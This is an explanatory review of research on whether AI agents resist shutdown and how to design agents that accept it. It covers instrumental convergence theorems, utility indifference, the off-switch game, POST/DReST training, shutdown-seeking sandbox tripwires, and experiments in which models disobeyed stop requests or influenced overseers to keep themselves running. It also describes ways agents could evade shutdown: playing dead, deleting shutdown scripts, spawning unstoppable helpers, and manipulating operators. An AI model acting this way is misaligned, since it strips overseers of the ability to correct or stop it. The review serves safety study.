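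He does find that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep her desires as they are, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival as such. He points out that if Sia is very disruptive, keeping her alive may leave more to chance than ending her life.

These results seem to conflict with the 18 arrangements out of 24. One reason for the difference is that Gallow's even odds are for a single decision, whereas the agent in the earlier example goes on to choose among the places it can reach. The other is that the two models assign values to different things. Turner and colleagues treat being off as one state with one reward, but in Gallow's model the world can turn out in many ways after Sia is off, and Sia may care a great deal about which of them happens. For example, an agent that wants people to reach Mars could get what it wants after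 being switched off.

Gallow's third bias, toward keeping choices open, is more relevant to shutdown than his conclusion suggests. He is right that keeping choices open is different from surviving, but an agent that is off has no later choices, so in this case the two largely coincide. In the discussion of a draft, Gallow said that an early act that opens up more choices also tends to be less predictable, so one bias favors it and another counts against it. He said he had no idea which would be stronger in the decision under discussion. If desires were random, then, we might expect a weak tendency to avoid shutdown, or none.

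The better reply is that nobody wants an agent with random desires. Gallow grants that it is fair to think training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. Companies select agents that finish long jobs, and most long jobs go better if the agent keeps running. An agent whose goals were served equally well by being off would be hard to sell. This supports a version of instrumental convergence for useful agents rather than for most possible minds. But customers also want agents that stop when told to, so the same commercial pressure could give an agent a reason to accept shutdown.

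Gallow's second bias matters when people stop a system to retrain it, since an agent that wants to keep its goals has another reason to resist. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A commenter on the paper's announcement replied that developers are likely to build AI systems with self-preserving preferences even if rationality doesn't require them, because humans have roughly that kind of preference and current systems seem to have it a bit too.

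### Goals that fit the same training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adds training to the model. The same behaviour in training can fit many different goals. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that reached the end every time could have learned to go to the coin or to go to the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent has learned a goal chosen at random from all the goals for which its behaviour in training was the best possible.

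The agent then faces a new situation, from which it cannot reach any state it visited in training. It can shut down and collect the off state's reward once, or continue to other states, some of which it can revisit forever. The proof starts with a goal that makes shutdown the best choice, then swaps the rewards that the goal assigns to two states.

If an agent values a reward 10% less for each step it is delayed, staying in one state forever is worth ten times that state's reward, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. Suppose the off state gives a reward of 12 once, and another state, such as an office where the agent can keep working, gives a reward of 1 at every step. Shutting down is worth 12 and working is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down is worth 1 and working is worth 120, so the agent keeps working. Both versions of the goal fit the training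 record equally well, because the agent never visited either state in training.

If there are nine states like the office, each goal that favours shutdown has nine different counterparts that favour carrying on, so at least nine-tenths of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. In general, the share is at least n/(n + 1), where n is the number of states that can take part in such a swap. As the agent becomes more patient, n grows, because an agent that cares more about the future gains more from states it can revisit.

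Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and invite others to test or relax them. One is that rewards are never negative, so no event while the agent is running can be worse for it than nothing happening. This matters because people usually want to stop an agent when carrying on would do harm, and an agent in this model cannot count that harm as a loss. The agent in this model also receives the off state's reward only once, whereas the agent in the four-state example keeps receiving it.

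Thorstad objects to the assumption that all goals consistent with an agent's training are equally likely. Someone who came across another person's pet albino snake, unattended, would leave it alone because they know about theft and about snakes, even though they had never been in that situation. If the assumption were true, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would be just as likely to take the albino snake as to leave it. Thorstad cites research on how models learn general features of situations and apply them to new cases. An agent that has learned to honour requests to stop in many settings may well honour one in a new setting.

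This is a strong objection to the fraction n/(n + 1), since nobody has shown that training selects goals at random. It is weaker against the more modest point that good behaviour in training can have more than one explanation. Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that a system with harmful goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. One agent may have learned to stop when people ask, and another to stop when disobedience would be noticed. Supervisors who can reward only what they notice would reward both equally. Better knowledge of snakes and theft would not remove the difference, because both agents already understand the request. Which explanation training tends to favour is an empirical question that the swap of rewards cannot answer.

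In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study whether agents that shut down in one environment still do so in a slightly different one. They start with an environment in which every policy within a certain margin of optimal shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, and prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies within half that margin shut down in fewer than N + 1 steps. The guarantee fails for a policy that "plays dead" by moving to a state that looks almost exactly like being off but which the agent can leave. A program that reports itself closed while a scheduled restart is pending might be an example. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet it can turn an agent that always shuts down into one that never does.

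For language models, Gunter and colleagues prove a limit on how fast the chance of failing to shut down can grow as inputs become less like those used in testing. This partly supports Thorstad, because it shows that an agent in a new situation need not behave as if its goal had been chosen at random. But their result for near-optimal agents requires knowing the reward function the agents are pursuing, which is uncertain in the CoinRun case.

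### Thornley's theorems

Thornley starts with an agent that already has preferences and makes no assumption about where its goals come from. The agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. In his worked example, the chance of shutdown is 0.3 if the agent leaves the button alone, 0.05 if it tries to prevent the press, and perhaps 0.9 if it tries to cause the press.

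His first theorem concerns agents that meet six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would choose or get after each action.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- It does not mind if probability moves between outcomes that it ranks as equal.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
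- It prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause a press if it prefers the opposite. Tampering has no downside for the agent in this setting, since it changes only the chance of a press. This result is useful for designers because it implies that if an agent prefers to stay on and still leaves the button alone, either the agent violates at least one of the conditions or tampering has some downside for it.

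An agent with no preference about the button would avoid the problem, but the second theorem suggests that such agents are unlikely to be useful. The theorem adds the condition that the agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or ranking them equally. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent ranks a short run with three facts equal to a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, which allows at most 6 ties. In at least 30 of the pairs, the agent prefers one run to the other, and so it often has a reason to influence the button.

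The third theorem no longer assumes that the agent can tamper without giving anything up. Suppose the fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step, as a reasonably patient researcher would, and is indifferent between discovering nothing at the next step and being off. It will then give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice to prevent shutdown. This is an uncomfortable result because people want agents that can accept short-term losses to finish long tasks.

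### What a request to stop tells the agent

Thorstad accepts most of Thornley's conditions for the sake of argument but thinks the model leaves out an important factor, a person asking the agent to stop. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he would rather eat it than not, but he drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes when he is asked, and Thornley's theorem covers only the preferences an agent has before anyone asks it to stop.

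A request to stop can change the agent's choice because it is evidence that something may be wrong. Suppose that finishing the trip booking is worth 1 to the agent if the dates are right and −1 if they are wrong, and that stopping is worth 0. If the traveller's request makes the agent think there is a 60% chance that the dates are wrong, the expected value of finishing is 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2. Interfering with the shutdown to finish the booking would then leave the agent worse off than stopping, even if interfering took no effort. People rarely stop a system for no reason, and if they can also say how worried they are, an emphatic request is evidence of a serious problem.

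The agent might also care about the request itself. If it wants to respect people's wishes, it will see a difference between disabling a button nobody has mentioned and disabling one that someone has said they want to press. Thornley's third condition then fails, because the agent cares whether it has tampered with the button.

Both points depend on the agent's beliefs and goals. If it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the dates are wrong, perhaps because it considers the traveller forgetful, finishing is still worth 0.8 and it still gains 0.2 by interfering. If its only goal is to complete the booking, it loses nothing by booking the wrong month, so the traveller's worry doesn't affect its choice. Nobody asked the agents in the Hugging Face attack to stop, but some of them knew they were exceeding what the user had authorised and gave this too little weight.

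Thornley anticipated training agents to dislike tampering, and he doubts that it can provide real assurance. The aversion might be too narrow. An agent trained not to block the shutdown button might still talk people out of pressing it, build a decoy button, enlist another agent, or make copies of itself that ignore the signal. No simple formula covers all of these, so the agent might learn a list of forbidden tricks instead of a general rule. The aversion might also be too weak. It could hold throughout training and then give way when the agent gets a chance to achieve its goal more fully than ever before.

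Thorstad answers that this specific training is necessary only if the agent is otherwise inclined to do terrible things and to ignore people who beg it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but will not eat him. This is a fair point about catastrophe, but less so about ordinary tasks. The trip agent could ignore a stop request just because it cares slightly more about the booking than about the request, and training agents mainly to finish their work could easily produce that preference. The dispute depends on how much weight agents give to what people want when it conflicts with the task, which none of the theorems can establish.

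### From resisting shutdown to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that writers on instrumental convergence often treat as one. The first is that power, money or continued operation might be useful for many goals. The second is that many agents might pursue them. The third is that many agents might pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Most people want their salary, but few would rob a bank and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Evidence for the first two claims therefore gives little support to the third.

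Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when, or whether, seeking power leads agents to disempower others. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow, argues that an agent that wants to keep its options open may lose some by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents left to deal with. A catastrophe would also make many goals much harder to achieve, including the trip agent's, since it needs an airline to sell it a ticket.

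Resistance would become catastrophic only if an agent cared far too little about human disempowerment, or cared so much about some other goal that achieving it could outweigh the loss. Thorstad doubts that capable language models will be like this, because they understand instructions much better than the simple systems in the standard examples of misplaced goals. Russell had imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would do the same. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence of what a model will say when someone describes an atrocity to it, but a model may act differently in the middle of a task, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

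The other side's most persuasive reply gives resistance a smaller role. Gunter and colleagues point out that an AI system which sought power but accepted shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would switch it off once they noticed. Resistance matters because it removes this remedy, even if the danger comes from something else. An agent could disable a shutdown script without wanting to rule anyone. Thorstad agrees that shutdown avoidance belongs in the larger argument as a reply to people who say we could just turn the machine off, but he insists that somebody still has to show why the machine would cause a catastrophe in the first place.

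Thornley and Thorstad also apply different tests. Thornley wants assurance that a powerful agent will stop, which an engineer has reason to require before releasing one. There is no such assurance if the agent is averse to shutdown and nobody knows how strongly. Thorstad wants grounds for believing that a catastrophe is likely and that shutdown would fail to prevent it, which someone estimating the probability of human extinction has reason to look for. The possibility of a weak aversion doesn't provide those grounds.

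Most shutdowns will involve much smaller stakes than human control of the future. If the trip agent delays its shutdown by a minute to finish the booking, the traveller may end up paying for non-refundable seats in the wrong month.

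## Can an agent be designed to accept being switched off?

An agent that loses something by stopping has a reason to keep going, so designers have tried to change what it would lose. Some proposals reward the agent for stopping or keep it unsure of what people want. Others make it neutral about how long it runs, or give it the goal of being switched off.

### Four conditions, and the trouble with a reward

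*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual statement of what a design should achieve. It defines a corrigible agent as one that (1) accepts correction and shutdown, (2) does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, (3) repairs or reports broken safety measures, and (4) stays correctable even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

An agent can meet the first condition and fail the rest. Suppose the trip agent stops as soon as the traveller tells it to. It still fails the second condition if it earlier hid a doubt about the dates so that the traveller wouldn't tell it to stop, and it fails the fourth if it handed the hotel booking to another agent that nobody can stop.

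Soares and colleagues would rather remove an agent's incentive to avoid correction than list the tricks it might use and penalise each one. They argue that a penalised agent would still have that incentive and would search for tricks missing from the list. They compare the penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

One way to try is to reward the agent for shutting down. The agent gets the value of its task if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward, c, if somebody does. The hard part is choosing c. Suppose the task is worth 1 and the chance of a press is 0.3. The agent can cut that chance to 0.05 by reassuring its operators falsely, or raise it to 0.9 by alarming them. Either trick takes effort that reduces the value of the task to 0.9. The agent's options are then worth:

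- leaving the button alone: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3c
- preventing a press: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05c
- causing a press: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9c

If c is below 0.62, the agent does best by preventing a press, and if c is above about 1.02, it does best by causing one. It leaves the button alone only when c is between these values. This safe range narrows as the agent loses less by preventing or causing a press, and if it loses nothing, the only safe value is exactly 1. Soares and colleagues prove general versions of both failures. Setting c too high may be the more dangerous mistake, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

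A fixed reward also stops working when the value of the task changes. If a fare sale doubles the value of finishing the booking, a reward that used to match that value is now too small, and the agent again has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button.

### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a way to keep the reward in balance, known as utility indifference. When someone presses the button, the agent gets the value of shutting down properly plus a compensation:

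compensation = expected value of the task if nobody presses − expected value of shutting down if somebody does

The first term makes up for the work the agent loses when the shutdown button is pressed, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. Subtracting the second term removes any reason to cause one. Soares and colleagues prove that, in a version of this design, the agent shuts down after a press and beforehand would not give up anything, however small, to change the chance of one.

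They also prove that, until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if it believed nobody ever will. It therefore has no reason to prepare for a shutdown, which explains the known faults. If it is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it will leave out the code that brings the machines safely to a halt, even if writing that code would take only a second. Machines that keep digging after a shutdown are bad by the agent's own standard for shutting down, but the compensation covers the loss in full, so the agent fails the fourth condition.

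Soares and colleagues use a coin toss to illustrate a stranger fault, in which the agent arranges to be switched off whenever things go badly, as if that could stop them from going badly. Heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth nothing, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent would value the task at 10, and its compensation for being shut down would rise to match. It therefore builds the arm. With more at stake, it might take wild gambles and count on a shutdown to make up for the losses.

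Later versions repair some of these faults. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes one called causal indifference, which gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown instructions and to avoid building helpers that ignore them. It still gives the agent no reason to tell people what they need to know. An agent booking a trip with this design would stop on request but might never mention that the dates look wrong.

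### Deferring to someone who knows better

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues look for an agent that benefits from having a working off switch. In their model, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has a plan whose value to the human is U, which the human knows and the robot can only estimate. The robot can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or let the human decide.

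Acting is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probabilities, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a perfectly rational human, the human allows the plan when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and is greater than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

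Suppose the trip agent has found non-refundable seats and is 90% sure of the dates. Buying the seats is worth +10 if the dates are right and −20 if they are wrong.

- Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The agent gains 2 by asking, so it has a reason to keep the switch working even without a threat of punishment or a special reward.

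Real travellers make mistakes. If the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the dates, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

The agent therefore defers only if 9 − 11e is more than 7, so e must be below 2/11, or about 18%. If it expects the wrong answer one time in five, it buys the seats without asking.

The agent tolerates less error from the traveller as it becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure of the dates, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only if the traveller errs less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that a robot has less reason to defer if it is very certain what an irrational human wants, as Wängberg and colleagues recount in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that,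 with an imperfectly rational human, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. This is a problem because an assistant that has booked someone's travel for years should be fairly certain what they want, and the traveller may be no more careful than before.

The philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025). First, an agent may not value learning. Deferring benefits the agent only because it brings in information, and the calculation above assumes that the agent weighs every outcome by its probability. An agent that judged plans by their best possible outcome would assign +10 to both asking and not asking, so the slightest delay would deter it from asking. Second, even an agent that values learning may not be certain to learn what people prefer, because the traveller's answer is only evidence of what the traveller wants.

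A more basic difficulty is that the robot in the game already wants what is best for the human. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent is uncertain, as the game requires, but only about how to achieve its goal, which doesn't help if the goal is wrong. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

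### What counts as control

The off-switch game treats the human's answer as something the agent can only predict, but an agent may also be able to influence it. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or respond to a request by opening a new chat window. Their definition of control therefore covers the human as well as the agent:

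- *Obedience*: if the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and any agents it has created shut down with certainty.
- *Vigilance*: the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect continuing to be worse than stopping.
- *Caution*: the expected result of stopping the agent is no worse than a neutral baseline of 0.

Carey and Everitt call an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that the human can expect such an agent to do no harm on balance. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and an obedient agent complies. The overall result is therefore at least as good as if the agent always stopped, and a cautious agent that always stopped could be expected to do no harm on balance.

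An agent is cautious if it can be stopped at any point in its work without causing harm. An agent that isn't cautious could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, a travel agent program that pays for the flight first and books the hotel last is not cautious between those two steps, because stopping it then would leave the traveller with a flight but no hotel.

The definition describes behaviour and its consequences, so researchers can test an agent against it without looking inside the agent. But it applies to an agent paired with a particular human, so the same agent could pass with an attentive user and fail with a tired one. It also permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt admit that an agent could pass if it cured cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, because the good outweighs the harm. And it requires constant supervision, which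 people hope to avoid by using an agent. Carey and Everitt therefore also define shutdown alignment, where the agent shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. This removes the need for supervision by requiring the agent to know what people want.

### No preference between a short run and a long one

Thornley's theorem about useful agents assumes that an agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or ranking them equally. His *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) proposes training agents that do not meet this condition. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, where a trajectory is a whole run, up to the moment the agent shuts down. The agent prefers a five-step run with more coins to one with fewer, but has no preference between any five-step run and any six-step run.

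Having no preference in this sense is different from ranking two runs equally. If the agent ranked them equally, adding one coin to the longer run would make it prefer that run, but a POST-agent would still have no preference. When it knows exactly how long each run will last, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

An agent that also picked at random between allowing and resisting a shutdown would be alarming. Thornley answers that, outside a toy environment, a competent agent never treats any length of operation as impossible. Allowing a shutdown might make an early end 99% likely, and resisting might make it 1% likely, but either choice leaves some chance of each length. The agent is therefore choosing between gambles over the same set of lengths, and it can prefer one to the other.

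Thornley also assumes that an agent with no preference between several results will not give anything up to change their odds. If an ice cream shop picks your flavour by spinning a wheel, and you have no preference between the flavours, you won't slip the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent that doesn't prefer long runs to short ones won't give anything up to make a long run more likely. He calls this property neutrality.

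He illustrates it with an agent whose training went wrong and left it caring only about paperclips. If it allows a shutdown, it makes one paperclip now and has a 10% chance of lasting long enough to make two more. If it resists, it gives up the first paperclip and has a 90% chance of making the two later ones.

| | Short run | Long run | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
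| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares allowing shutdown with resisting it separately for short and long runs. Allowing scores higher in both, by 1 to 0 in a short run and 3 to 2 in a long one, so the agent allows shutdown even though its goal is still terrible. Thornley intends neutrality as a backstop for agents like this one, whereas the off-switch game requires an agent that already wants to help.

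The guarantee applies only when the agent would lose something by resisting shutdown. Interfering with a shutdown usually takes at least a little time, but it could also be useful to the agent. Suppose an agent needs to free disk space and the easiest file to delete is the shutdown script. It gains by deleting the script however long it then runs, so neutrality does not prevent the deletion.

Neutrality also doesn't stop an agent from building other agents that resist shutdown. A researcher who co-wrote a later paper on the proposal concedes this in a discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. He expects the risk to be modest, because the easiest agent to build is a copy, which would also be neutral, and because a neutral agent would not give anything up to hide what it was doing from people who might stop it.

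### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to have these preferences in gridworlds, which are small grids where an agent moves one square at a time. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to neural networks and language models. In one of their grids, the agent shuts down after two steps, enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a certain square, it gets one more step and can reach a coin worth 4 instead.

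An ordinary reward for coins would teach the agent to take the extra step every time. The new reward, called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories), pays less for a length that the agent has already chosen often. The agent plays the same grid many times, and its reward on each run is:

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (value of coins collected ÷ most it could collect in a run of that length)

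Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current run, n is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has now chosen, and k is the number of available lengths. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. After ten long runs in a row, another perfect long run earns a reward of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, while a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻⁵, or about 1.69. All the runs look the same to the agent, so it cannot alternate on purpose. It does best by choosing each length half the time and collecting as much as it can in every run.

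Cullen and colleagues score the agent on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses evenly, about 0.47 if it chooses one length 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the agent's coin total as a share of the highest possible total for a run of the same length, averaged over the lengths it chooses.

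On grids they had not seen in training, agents trained in the ordinary way scored 0 for neutrality, and DReST agents scored about 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm. The DReST agents were also 11% or 18% more useful on those grids, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, so random choices probably kept the DReST agents from memorising particular grids.

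The tests on language models are more relevant to present systems. An updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They were trained on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each with four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. Before training, Qwen chose a long run 99.5% of the time and Llama 79%. After training, when given new kinds of task, both models chose a long run about half the time and almost never chose a bad run.

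Cullen and colleagues then gave the models a different kind of question, in which they could give up some of their score to make a later shutdown more likely. As in the paperclip example, this trade raised the expected score but lowered the score in a run of any given length. DReST training cut Qwen's average probability of making this trade from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Training had covered only choices between runs of known length, so this is some evidence that neutrality follows from POST in practice as well as in Thornley's proof.

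But a neutral agent should never give anything up to postpone shutdown, and 0.30 is well above zero. When postponing shutdown required no sacrifice, Qwen was close to indifferent about doing it. The theory predicts this indifference, but it is also the theory's weak point. Llama became reluctant to postpone shutdown even when postponing would have improved its score at every length, so it seems to have learned a cruder rule. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to keep itself running. Training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%, which is still high.

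### The safety tax

A safety tax is the usefulness a system loses when it is made safer. Thorstad argues that the tax on POST-agents is high and that the usefulness measure does not reflect it. In the grid with two coins, an ordinary agent takes the extra step every time and collects 4. A neutral agent takes it half the time and collects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 on average. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because each collects as much as possible in a run of the length it chose.

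If the distant coin is worth 100 instead of 4, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 51. Thorstad points out that the loss can grow without limit as the coin gets more valuable. With two lengths, the neutral agent always gets at least half as much as the ordinary agent, but with ten lengths it could lose nearly nine-tenths of what the ordinary agent gets. People often want an agent to keep working because it can do more good with more time.

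Cullen and colleagues chose their measure knowing that it differs from the everyday idea of usefulness. An agent that collected the most coins overall would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they are trying to remove. They also rely on Thornley's argument that random choices of length are a feature of toy grids. Under further conditions, he proves that a POST-agent facing uncertain lengths maximises expected value as if it could not affect how long it will run. Such an agent can still plan ahead. If the trip agent thinks it will probably have an hour, it can spend forty minutes looking for a better fare.

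This is a good answer for most work, though Cullen and colleagues have yet to measure how much such agents achieve overall. Neutral agents would do worse at tasks in which staying on is part of the job. For example, a neutral agent would not spend its own budget to renew the server it runs on, even if its owner would gladly pay. The owner could renew the server instead, so this drawback is probably small, but it grows the longer people want to leave an agent unattended.

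Thorstad also compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons, "If I am going to jail, I would rather have kept my money, and if I am not, I would rather have kept it too." The dodger forgets that paying taxes keeps people out of jail. Thornley had already answered a similar objection about paying someone to protect your car's windshield. Paying makes sense because you would rather pay and have an intact windshield than keep the money and have a broken one. The neutral agent has no similar preference for a long run over a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. This defends the agent's rationality, but the drawback remains because its owner may well have the preference that the agent lacks.

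### Agents that want to be off

A more drastic approach is to make shutdown the agent's goal. Gunter and colleagues describe a 2016 model by Jarryd Martin and others in which every state has a negative reward except being off, which has zero. The agent goes directly to the off state, so it is fairly safe but does no useful work.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose keeping the off switch out of reach of an agent that seeks shutdown, so that it has to work to be shut down. They argue that this goal would also act as a "tripwire", because an agent that found a way to escape human control would use it to shut down instead of doing harm. The main worry, raised by Soares and colleagues, is that such an agent might manipulate or alarm people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this problem is not so serious.

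Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, describes how such a tripwire might be built. The agent's main goal is to shut down, and its second goal is to be helpful if it can't. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. The outer sandbox is as strong as the makers can build. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an agent with any worrying ability can get out and reach a simple off switch just outside. The switch could be, for example, a web page that shuts the agent down if anyone visits it. An agent that gains free access to the internet, or learns to talk people into visiting web pages for it, can then shut down at once.

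Conitzer describes several ways this could go wrong. The agent might choose a terrible way of shutting down, such as blowing up the world. It might first launch other AI systems to make sure it stays off, or spend a long time rearranging the world so that its plan can't fail. If pressing the button did not really end its operation, the agent might gather resources to press it repeatedly. A language model trained to complete every objective might delay the shutdown until it had finished its second goal. It might also waste time looking for a way to shut down when it should be working.

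Other dangers involve people. After an agent has shut itself down, its makers could repeatedly strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the agent until the sandbox no longer gives any warning. People could also come to depend on a system that works well for years before it finds the way out. Conitzer therefore suggests exits that an agent can find immediately or not at all.

He also sketches a proof that nobody would ever build a dangerous system this way, and acknowledges that it assumes a lot. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which the agent can already leave the inner sandbox. The makers must test a system between those two levels, that system must press the button at once, and the makers must then stop building stronger ones. The proof also requires that ability doesn't make large sudden jumps, because a jump could skip the range between the two levels.

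### What each design assumes

These designs differ most in what they need from the agent's goals. The off-switch game needs an agent that already wants to do what is best for people, so it helps least when training has produced the wrong goal and people most need an off switch. Utility indifference, POST and shutdown-seeking are meant to work whatever else the agent wants, but training must instil one precise attitude to shutdown that holds in situations nobody tested. Thornley thinks an attitude to the length of a run is easier to instil than good values, because trainers can see how long a run lasted and reward it accurately. Cullen and colleagues say they have yet to test this.

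Cullen and colleagues also say that many proposals are hard to build with machine learning or hard to test on today's agents. They name three with experimental support: POST, a class of learning algorithms that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied in 2016, and a training method by R. J. Hudson. Hudson's method teaches an agent to plan as if it could refuse shutdown requests without penalty, but to accept them when they come.

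| Design | What it assumes | Experiments that Cullen and colleagues cite |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | The agent's values accept an exact correction, and somebody else makes sure that its helpers stop too | None |
| Off-switch game | The agent wants what people want, is unsure what that is, and trusts their answers | None |
| POST | Training removes preferences about length, and resisting always costs something | Gridworlds and small language models |
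| Shutdown-seeking | Dangerous abilities lead to the off switch first, and people heed the warning | None |

In the language model experiments, Cullen and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions and measured the probability the model gave each option. An agent in the middle of a long task would have no list of options, and would have to recognise for itself that deleting a file or restarting a program affects its own shutdown. The researchers plan to test DReST on agents that operate computers.

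## Do today's AI agents stop when told to?

Most of these designs exist only on paper or in small experiments. When an agent in ordinary use stops on request, it does so because its model was trained to follow instructions, and "stop" is one. But the agent has also been told to finish its task, so researchers have begun testing what it does when the two instructions conflict.

### Interrupting an agent at work

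In October 2026, *ShutdownMod* reported 63,000 such tests on seven models. The researchers took recordings of agents doing software work, cut each one off partway, added a request to stop, and gave the result to a model as though the model were in the middle of the job. They used 50 recordings from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (bugs from real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (hard command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (sessions in which real developers worked with a coding agent). Each model faced six kinds of request at ten points in every recording.

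One request read "Stop now, please" and told the agent not to continue. The others gave a source or a reason: an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, a need for the computing power because of a breakdown elsewhere, a scheduled shutdown, the cancellation of the task, or a budget that was 95% spent. The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check who had sent the request. Each request carried a cryptographic signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the agent knew which key belonged to its operator.

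The models disobeyed 0.8% of the requests to stop in the SWE-bench Verified recordings, 1.4% in the developers' sessions and 3.6% in the Terminal-Bench 2 tasks. Disobeying meant postponing, refusing or trying to carry on with the task. Empty and garbled replies counted as neither stopping nor disobeying. Operators mainly want to know whether the agent stopped, and the models clearly did so in 96.8%, 96.7% and 90.3% of cases, respectively.

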